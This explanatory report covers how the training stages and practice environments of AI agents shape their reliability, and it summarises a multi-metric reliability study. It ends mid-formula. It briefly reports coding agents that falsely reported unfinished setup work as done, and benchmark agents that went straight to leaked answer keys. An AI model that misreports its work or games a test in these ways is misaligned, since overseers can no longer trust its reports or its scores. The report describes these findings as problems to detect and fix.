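# How training coverage and quality limit the reliability of AI agents

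## AI agents and how they are trained

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, the model can write "look up order 4471" but can't look up the order. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out such actions by running tools. It also gives the model its instructions, lists the tools it may call and limits what those tools can access. The environment is the setting in which the tools take effect. For a coding agent, this is a folder of files and a terminal, while for a customer service agent it is the order database, the payment system, the shop's rules and the customer.

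### One pass through the loop

This report uses an invented example throughout, a retailer's agent that handles refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness assembles a prompt from the retailer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's message. The model reads the prompt and either replies to the customer or requests a tool. Here it requests an order lookup. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which now has the price and delivery date and can request the next tool. A typical refund takes about eight such steps.

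*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Two features of it affect reliability. First, the prompt grows with each step, because tool results and any mistakes stay in it until it nears the limit of what the model can read at once (its context window). The harness then replaces the history with a shorter version. Second, the loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. Unless someone adds a check, the harness then hands back control without verifying the work, such as whether the money went to the right card.

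*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in reinforcement learning notation. At step t the agent receives a state s_t and, given the task x, draws an action a_t from its policy π_θ(a_t | s_t, x). The environment returns a reward r_t and a new state s_(t+1). In many practical cases the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In an ordinary deployment those weights stay fixed while the agent works, so how it handles an unusual request depends only on what training put into the weights and what the harness and the environment put into the prompt.

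### What each stage of training can teach

Developers set a model's weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full public account of six open models, from the first data to the final test.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model is trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge and command of language at this stage. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the text was 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Such training data probably includes thousands of refund policies and many complaints about them, but pre-training collections usually contain almost no agent interactions (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026, *Priming Base Models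 for Agentic Post-Training*). The closest naturally occurring material, such as whole code repositories with their histories, is often far longer than the 4,000 to 8,000 tokens that pre-training typically handles at a time.

Mid-training is meant to fill that gap. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final stages, usually on more specialised data with some general data mixed in. Singhal and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA mid-trained one model on 500 billion tokens. About 41% came from code changes and the discussions around them, 20% from whole repositories and 10% from recordings of agents at work. They then fine-tuned this model and a copy without mid-training in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs that an agent must fix, the success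 rate was 64.5% with mid-training and 60.7% without.

In an earlier and smaller run by the same team, mid-training added less than one point on that benchmark without the agent recordings and 3.8 points with them. On this measure, a modest supply of recordings of agents doing the job helped more than a large supply of natural data, the artefacts that programmers leave behind. The comparison covers one fairly small model, and the team kept the natural data for other reasons, including steadier results when the harness changes. Still, it is direct evidence that knowing about a kind of work and being able to carry it out through tools come partly from different data.

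In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect complete demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a teacher (a person or a stronger model) doing the task, and train the model to reproduce the agent's side of them. This is an efficient way to teach form, such as how to call a particular tool, what to look up before paying, and when to ask the customer a question. One good demonstration of a task is enough to train on. However, a plain recording can be no better than the teacher, and *K2-Horizon* puts considerable engineering into getting around this limit. For instance, a second model that can see the answer prompts the teacher when it is about to submit flawed work.

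Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the demonstrations. The model attempts the task itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards the better ones. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes a group of attempts at the same task with scores r_1 to r_G and gives attempt i the value

A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

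Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at one request, of which one succeeds (score 1) and three fail (score 0). The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives roughly +1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each failed one. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, and the model may learn a method that no demonstrator would have supplied.

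The same formula shows when RL stops working. If all four attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so the K2-Horizon team discards such groups. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the business of building RL tasks and heard repeatedly that an agent should succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Liu and colleagues found that their model still scored near zero on SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, after extensive RL. They had to train it on expert demonstrations before continuing. An agent would likewise learn nothing from RL on a kind of refund it always gets wrong, however often it came up in training.

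SFT often comes before RL. The K2-Horizon team reversed the order for its largest model, which makes it possible to see what each stage contributed. The team measured progress on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works in a live terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The model passed 37.8% of attempts after mid-training, 46.1% after RL and 70.2% after SFT. The RL included no tasks related to this benchmark, so the gain from RL carried over from training on other tasks.

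The team also tracked one bad habit across the training stages. When the terminal showed nothing new because a command was still running, the mid-trained agent tended to interrupt it. In 12.9% of its attempts, it did this for five or more turns in a row. RL barely changed the figure (11.6%), while SFT reduced it to below 1%. The training data may explain the difference. In the SFT demonstrations recorded in this harness, the agent waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow an unchanged screen. In the terminal recordings from the last part of mid-training, the agent waits in none of the 446 such turns.

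A missing example may have caused this failure, but this was not a controlled test. SFT also taught the model the reply format that this harness requires, and replies that the harness could not parse fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. The agent had already begun to wait during RL, before the model had seen any demonstrations from this harness. At that stage, it waited about half the time when it repeated itself, and the demonstrations made this behaviour dependable.

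### Why practice environments are expensive

RL needs an environment where a model can attempt the same task many times and fail without doing harm. The retailer cannot let a half-trained model issue 128 trial refunds to one real customer and then compare the results. It needs a copy of its systems that returns to the same starting point each time, a simulated customer, and a grader that can tell a correct outcome from a wrong one. The K2-Horizon team built roughly this for its tool-use training and ran 128 attempts per task. The agent works on a snapshot of a real database, a second language model writes the user's replies where a task calls for conversation, and the score combines automatic checks on the final state of the database with the verdicts of a grading model. Liu and colleagues point out that records from live service are a poor substitute because they mostly hold a single attempt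 at each request, made by an earlier version of the model.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that the computing for RL costs about $2,400 per task. At those prices, a thousand tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million to write and about $2.4 million to train on. A large AI developer could afford that in any one field, but less easily in every field at once. Several interviewees thought quality control was a tighter constraint than money.

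Access to software is a separate obstacle to training. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used data on US occupations to list about 16,600 software applications that people use at work. Only about 3,400 of them, a fifth, met the conditions for making a self-contained copy for agents to practice on. The software had to be free, work without an online account, have a graphical interface and need no hardware that cannot be simulated. A retailer's in-house refund system would presumably fail because outsiders cannot install it.

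Some realistic training environments are becoming cheaper to build. Building one by hand often takes experts weeks per application. Aggarwal and colleagues had coding agents do it, and produced environments for 200 applications with more than 10,000 tasks. They needed a second agent to check the work, because the coding agents sometimes left placeholder data in the software, or stopped at the setup screen and reported the job finished. Expense is therefore becoming a weaker explanation for gaps in training on software that is free and can be copied, but it has weakened much less for closed business systems.

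Training also requires a way to grade the agent's work. A test suite can show in seconds whether a program runs. But the retailer's own managers may disagree about whether to refund a loyal customer who missed the deadline by two days, and RL will push the model towards whichever answer the grader rewards. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautioned that other work may not have seen the same gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern from METR, an evaluation organisation. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful. The tasks an agent has practised therefore depend heavily on what its developers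 could afford to simulate and knew how to score.

### The refund agent in numbers

The strongest agents of late 2026 are nonetheless very capable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well agents navigate novel interactive environments, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks that took the model roughly 40 minutes each. Newer models have already followed it. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, used GPT-6 Astra to run 20 to 50 other agents in parallel, starting and stopping their work as results came in.

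The retailer's agent is good on average too. It handles 1,000 requests a week, of which 900 are routine (a cracked kettle, a wrong size) and 100 are unusual, such as a gift bought partly with store credit or an order shipped in two parcels, one of which was lost.

| Requests | Number per week | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 98% | 882 | 18 |
| Unusual | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
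| All | 1,000 | 94.2% | 942 | 58 |

The unusual requests, a tenth of the total, cause 40 of the 58 failures. If the retailer made the agent perfect on routine requests, 40 failures a week would remain, compared with 20 if it raised the agent's success rate on unusual requests to the 98% it achieves on routine ones.

Training that never included such cases may explain only some of the 40 failures. The written policy may not cover store credit, or the lookup tool may show only one of the two parcels. In either case, a better-trained model would lack the same information. The training may also have included split orders but graded them wrongly. A few failures would be ordinary mistakes of the kind that also cause 18 routine requests to fail. Some of these problems require changes to the model's weights and others to the software and rules around it. How many of the 40 failures come from gaps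 in training, and what can the retailer, or the developer of its model, do about them?

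## Reliability and how it differs from average success

The refund agent's 94.2% is an average success rate, the share of one week's requests that it got right. Engineers define reliability more specifically, as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. A pump might have a 99% chance of running for 1,000 hours on clean, cool water. A buyer could infer very little from that figure about how long the pump would last on hot slurry.

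The reliability of the retailer's agent depends on both the period and the conditions. If each request is an independent draw from the usual mix, the agent has a 94.2% chance of getting one right but only a 30% chance of getting twenty right in a row (0.942^20). The 94.2% also depends on one request in ten being unusual. If that share doubles after Christmas, the same agent's success rate falls to 90.4% (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%) and its chance of getting twenty right in a row falls to 13%.

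In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) explain why the engineering definition is hard to apply to agents. It requires specifying what counts as a failure, which requests the system will face and how often, and what range of conditions the reliability claim covers. But an agent can pay the right refund after skipping the identity check, which may or may not count as a failure. Customers can write anything, and the software and data around the agent keep changing. The team therefore measures several aspects of an agent's behaviour separately instead of computing a single probability of failure-free operation.

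### Two agents with the same average

Agents can also give different results on the same task from one attempt to the next. Suppose agent A always solves 80 of 100 test tasks and never solves the other 20, while agent B solves each of the 100 with probability 0.8. Both average 80%. Researchers separate them with two measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If p_t is the probability of success on task t and the attempts are independent, then

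pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_t)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of (p_t)^k.

| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

Among agents that average 80%, B has the lowest possible pass^5 and A has the highest, and real agents fall somewhere between.

Which agent is better depends on the job. A programmer with a good test suite can rerun B until the tests pass, and will almost always get a working program within five tries. The retailer has one chance with each customer, and B would refuse some people a refund that it grants to others with the same claim. A at least fails on the same tasks each time, so staff can take over those tasks if they can recognise them.

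The difference also matters for the 40 unusual requests that the refund agent gets wrong each week. If the model never learned something a request requires, it will probably fail on every attempt, as A does, and trying again won't help. If the model fails only sometimes, it can evidently do the task. But consistent failure doesn't prove a gap in training, because a tool that hides the second parcel would also cause it.

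### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
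| Robustness | Does it still succeed when something around the task changes? | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

Like Princeton's framework, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats repeated runs as only one part of reliability, because real users rephrase their requests, connections to other software fail and data formats change.

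Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A scores 1 overall, because the 20 tasks it never solves each score 1, as do the 80 it always solves. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

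The team first published a faulty version of this formula. It gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted the same as an almost even split. Four readers independently reported the mistake, according to the team's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The final paper uses the corrected version. The corrected score is still too high for an agent tested only a few times, because a few runs can have the same result by chance. Agent B would score 0.49 on average with five runs per task and 0.57 with three.

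Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

Predictability is measured from the confidence c, between 0 and 1, that the agent states after each task and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that was 90% sure and failed loses 0.81 on that task, while one that was 30% sure and failed loses 0.09. Calibration compares stated confidence with the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, the tasks it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

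The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The overall score isn't a probability, so an agent that scores 0.87 doesn't necessarily succeed at anything 87% of the time.

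### How the team tested the agents

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, each tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation and reading files, and the short answers must match an answer key. People typically get over 90% of the questions right. τ-bench (tau-bench) is much closer to the refund agent's job. A language model plays an airline customer, and the agent has to follow the airline's written rules while it looks up and changes bookings. The agent passes a task if the database ends up in the expected state. The study uses 26 of the 50 airline tasks, for reasons explained below.

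Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. At that setting, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and changing server load.

To test robustness, the team had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The team also reformatted data without changing its meaning, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made tool calls fail at random 20% of the time.

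The fault test is probably milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021).

### What the team found

Overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The figures below come from the tracker, mostly from its *Provider* page for Google and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

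| Model and test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
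| Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Accuracy and reliability are on different scales, so a smaller rise in reliability doesn't by itself show that it lags behind accuracy. Even Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model in the study, has an overall reliability of about 0.7. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro halved its predecessor's error rate but closed less than a fifth of the gap to perfect reliability. On the airline tasks, it cut errors by a little over a third and the reliability gap by about a quarter. Google's smaller Flash models are an exception, since they roughly halved both the error rate and the reliability gap on the airline tasks between versions 2.5 and 3.5. Reliability therefore does lag behind accuracy on GAIA,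 but the lag is weaker and less regular in structured customer service.

**Consistency.** The tracker's *GPT-5.5* page reports an accuracy of 79.5% on 26 tasks, which fits 62 successes in 78 runs and so suggests three runs per task. (Five runs per task, as in the paper, can't produce that percentage.) If so, the outcome consistency of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on exactly five tasks. It must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time and failed two or three every time, so its pass^3 is about 0.7 and its pass@3 about 0.9. Of its 16 failed runs, six or nine were on tasks it never solved. GPT-5.5 thus has much in common with both agent A and agent B.

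An agent can also score high on consistency by failing consistently. Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5% of its airline runs, but the tracker's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives it an outcome consistency of 0.761, compared with 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of approaching a task. Agents repeated the same mix of actions more consistently than the same order. On GAIA, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81 for the mix and 0.61 for the order.

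**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, though one lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA when tools failed. Rewording caused more trouble. When the same GAIA questions were phrased differently, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%, or 69% of its original level. Newer models generally do better. The team thinks the airline tasks are more forgiving because they leave few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

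**Predictability.** Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on the airline tasks, and not for every model there. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.57 for discrimination on those tasks, so its confidence was barely better than a coin toss at separating its successes from its failures. Some of the gain in calibration may come from higher accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 95% sure has a calibration score of 0.65 when it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.85 when it succeeds 80% of the time, even though it is no better at predicting its failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but calibration does not seem to be. Evidence from other studies is needed to establish whether agents can foresee their failures.

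**Safety.** Newer models broke the airline's rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of its runs without a violation, and GPT-5.5 completed 94%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The team describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's average severity on the airline tasks was 0.6, between medium and high, and that average comes from only about five runs. A language model did the judging, which the team lists as a limitation.

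### Errors in the tests

The team left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them in 2025. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight it wasn't allowed to cancel. Some tasks were too vague to have a single right answer, and some required bookings on dates that had already passed.

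The effect on scores was large. The tracker's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks, which covers a high-effort setting of the model, lists an accuracy of 51.6%. The page with the same title for the 26 sound tasks lists 67.7%. If both figures come from the same runs, the agent passed only about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks. Some of those passes may also have been mistakes, because the agent could pass certain tasks only by breaking the rules.

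For the same agent, calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and discrimination from 0.62 to 0.75. This is expected, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Across all the agents, predictability and safety almost always improved on the sound tasks, while consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. Faulty tasks can therefore make an agent look much less capable than it is, and they also distort the evidence on whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

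GAIA had the opposite problem, because a high score could have come from having seen the answers. The team found that a file within the agent's reach held the answer key, that file paths containing the benchmark's name could reveal which test the agent was taking, and that copies of the answers were available online. In many cases the agent went straight to one of those copies. The team has since removed the answers and the name from the files and blocked the common online copies. It also withdrew an older harness for the airline test for the same reason, since the worked examples it gave the agent included some of the test tasks, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

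### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would need no separate work on reliability, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. But they point out that current agents are well short of 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

Measuring outcome consistency adds little when an agent's average success is close to 100%, but it can add much more when the average is closer to 50%. An agent with average success a can't have a long-run outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.92 at 98%, the refund agent's rate on routine requests. At 60%, its rate on unusual requests, the minimum is 0.04, so the average is almost no help in predicting whether the same requests fail every time. On GAIA, GPT-5.5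 and another agent in the study have similar accuracy (62.8% and 68.5%) but outcome consistencies of 0.60 and 0.84.

GAIA may soon be of little use for measuring further progress. Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results, lists a best score of 92.36%, with the top results mostly from systems that combine several models. Agents seem to have more room to improve in customer service. As of November 20, 2026, the leading model in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results had scored 80.0% on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor. High test accuracy also doesn't show how agents perform when customers phrase things differently, or how much damage the remaining failures do.

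Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that always takes the same steps may get stuck when one of them stops working. The team replies that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a single overall score, since two companies with different purposes would rank the same agents differently. The retailer needs identical claims to get identical decisions, but may care much less whether the agent checks the delivery date before or after the price.

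The study's most serious limitation is its narrow evidence. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error on an accuracy of 80% could be as high as eight points. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% and GPT-5.5's 79.5% is therefore very weak evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more accurate. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results don't directly describe the strongest agents of late 2026.

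The team also used only one harness for each benchmark. It acknowledges that others could give quite different results, and plans to test widely used ones such as Claude Code. Results on its own leaderboard suggest that the choice of harness could matter a lot. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, the *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists a success rate of 33.3% for that model with the harness that the reliability study used for GAIA, and 42.2% with another. The same model reached 77.8% with Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. These success rates come from a different benchmark and don't measure reliability, but a model whose accuracy more than doubles with a change of harness could well have a different pattern of failures too. The retailer would need to repeat the reliability measurements with its own harness, tools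 and mix of requests before relying on them.

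## What it means for training to cover a task

To work out how many of the refund agent's 40 weekly failures on unusual requests come from gaps in training, we need to define a gap. If training covered only exact copies of its tasks, every live request would fall in a gap, since at least the customer and the order number differ. A looser definition, which counts a request as covered if the model has read about refunds, would leave no gaps at all.

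Training covers a task if it included at least one task of the same kind. An agent's training coverage is the share of its tasks in deployment that training covers, counting each task as often as it occurs. Coverage therefore depends on the work the agent will do and on which differences from a training task still count as the same kind of task.

| What is new | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Only the details (the same task) | Another cracked kettle, with a different name and order number |
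| The task, in a known environment | A first claim for a missing part, with the usual tools and policy |
| The interface | The usual claim, after the retailer changes its order software |
| The domain | Insurance claims instead of refunds |
| The combination of known skills | An order with both store credit and a lost parcel, when training had each separately |

An agent's coverage can be very different at different levels. The model almost certainly wasn't trained on the retailer's in-house software, so coverage is zero if the interface has to match, but it may be close to 100% if any online shop counts as a match. The levels also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty, because a new combination in entirely familiar software can be harder than a simple claim in new software.

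Researchers define these boundaries differently. Liu and colleagues call generalisation in-domain when the test tasks are new but the environment is the same or similar, and cross-domain when the tools, states or goals differ substantially. By their definition, an agent that learned to shop on Amazon is still in-domain on eBay, although the interface is new. They add that much of the published evidence that RL "generalises" is in-domain. Success on "unseen tasks" may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a distant domain, which needs to be tested with separate transfer experiments.

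### A familiar refund under a new rule

Suppose the retailer decides that refunds on gifts will go to the recipient as store credit instead of to the buyer's card. A customer then returns an unopened kettle that was a birthday present. Training included many such returns, the model can use the tools, and the harness puts the new rule in the prompt. But no training task contained this rule, so it is not obvious whether training covered the request.

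Whether training covers the gift rule depends on how much the rules varied in training. If every training refund went back to the card, the model could have earned full marks without reading the policy, and it may well keep refunding the card. If the training tasks came with hundreds of policies, and the right action changed with the policy, the model had to learn to read a rule and apply it. The gift rule would then be a new task in a known environment. The same number of refund examples could produce either model, so coverage depends on whether training varied the things that determine the right answer.

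The retailer can test this by giving the agent the same request under two policies that call for different actions. If the agent takes the right action under each policy across many such pairs, it can handle refunds under written rules, including ones that are new to it. If it acts the same way under both policies, possible causes include a gap in training and the harness cutting the policy out of a long prompt.

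### Coverage as the probability of a good answer

A list of training tasks describes what went into a model, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage by the model's own probabilities instead. They compare the model with a reference, which can be the data it learned from or an expert at the task. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives response y to request x, and π̂(y | x) the probability that the model does. For a chosen number N,

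Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where requests come from the usual mix and responses from the reference. Despite the name, a large value means poor coverage. It is the share of the reference's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to give.

An experienced clerk can serve as the reference. For a cracked kettle, the clerk always refunds the full price and the model does so with probability 0.9, so the ratio of the clerk's probability to the model's is about 1.1. When half an order is lost, the clerk always refunds the missing half and the model does so with probability 0.01, so the ratio is 100. If 6% of the clerk's responses have a ratio of 100 or more, Cov_100 is 0.06.

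This quantity governs best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N responses and a scorer keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that the method falls short of the reference's success rate by Cov_N, up to a constant factor, when the number of attempts is proportional to N. A response with probability 1/100 turns up about once in 100 attempts, so around 100 attempts per request would bring the model to within about six percentage points of the clerk. The result assumes a scorer that recognises the right response, which the retailer may not have.

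Average prediction quality is a worse guide than coverage. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, an average penalty for giving low probability to text that occurs. A model can improve this average on common text while becoming less likely to produce correct answers that were already rare. In an experiment on graph problems, Chen and colleagues found that the model's cross-entropy improved steadily while its coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted best-of-N success better than cross-entropy did when N was large.

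The main theorem shows that next-token prediction tends to give a model good coverage of its training data, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy. But the theorem assumes that the data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability. If the data contain almost nothing on half-lost orders, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to handle them. Developers also usually can't calculate Cov_N, because the formula requires the true probabilities behind the training data. They can instead run the model many times on a task and count the successes.

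### When every attempt fails

The model has to produce a good answer during training before RL can make that answer more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99^8). Group-based RL learns nothing from the other 92.3% of groups, in which every attempt fails, or from groups in which every attempt succeeds. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the chance of a useless group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of success per attempt and G is the number of attempts.

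| Chance of success per attempt | Useless groups, 8 attempts | Useless groups, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 27.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | almost none |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 98% | 85.1% | 7.5% |

Larger groups of attempts make rare successes usable for training but take more compute, and no group size helps when the chance of success is zero. Many attempts can be wasted on problems where they all get the same result. Before RL, one small model got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. Koyluoglu's method predicts which problems will give mixed results and trains on those, which increased the gain from training by about 32%. Because it selects problems the model can already solve some of the time, it can't by itself teach the model to solve problems it never gets right.

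*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the starting probability directly. The researchers used RL to train models to produce one exact line of film dialogue, rewarding only the complete line. A model that initially produced the line in about 3.5% of attempts made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned it. Another model, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The second model was also smaller, which could have contributed, but the researchers also changed the starting probability of individual models. Extra training on the line beforehand made RL succeed quickly, and training that pushed the line's probability to nearly zero made RL fail completely.

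Developers can get around this limit by changing the reward or the starting point. Clay and colleagues found that RL could teach behaviour a model almost never produced if near misses also earned some reward. For the refund agent, that might mean partial credit for finding both parcels even when the final amount is wrong. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes starting the model partway through a known solution. On a set of hard problems, ordinary RL solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. With the head start, the model could learn from a substantial fraction of the problems it had always failed. Both methods need someone who knows what a partial solution looks like, so the reward or the prompt supplies some of the missing coverage.

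A list of the skills a model has trained on is not enough to establish coverage, because the model may still fail to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to perform each step from its chance of ever producing the whole solution. In artificial tasks with three small models, some versions performed every step reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations was enough for RL to start working. Similarly, a refund model that handles store credit and lost parcels correctly on their own could fail on every order that involves both, and more practice on either one alone might not help.

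Even so, the tasks a model can solve before RL don't set a fixed limit on what it can solve afterwards. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared RL-trained agents with their base models, giving them more attempts and more rounds of tool use. On tool-use tasks, the gap between them widened. If RL only made existing successes more frequent, the base models should have caught up with enough attempts, as several studies had found on mathematics problems. Qu points out that a finite number of attempts can't show whether a solution is impossible or just very rare, so the base models may already have had some of these apparently new abilities at very low probability. The difference hardly matters to the retailer, which can't wait for a success that comes once in a million attempts.

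Training on some tasks can also make others learnable. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of distinct queries shifted from uniform to mixed results during training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL added most when pre-training had included a limited but real amount of difficult material. In that case, RL raised the rate of solving much harder problems within 128 attempts by more than 22 points. However, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, RL on final outcomes may need exponentially many graded attempts to improve much on the base model. Chen and colleagues say that the minimum conditions for RL to succeed remain unclear.

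### Estimating the share of unseen requests

The retailer can estimate how much of its coming work will be new to its own records, even though it has no list of what it hasn't seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If N₁ kinds of request appear exactly once among n recorded requests, the chance that the next request is of an unseen kind is approximately

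N₁ / n.

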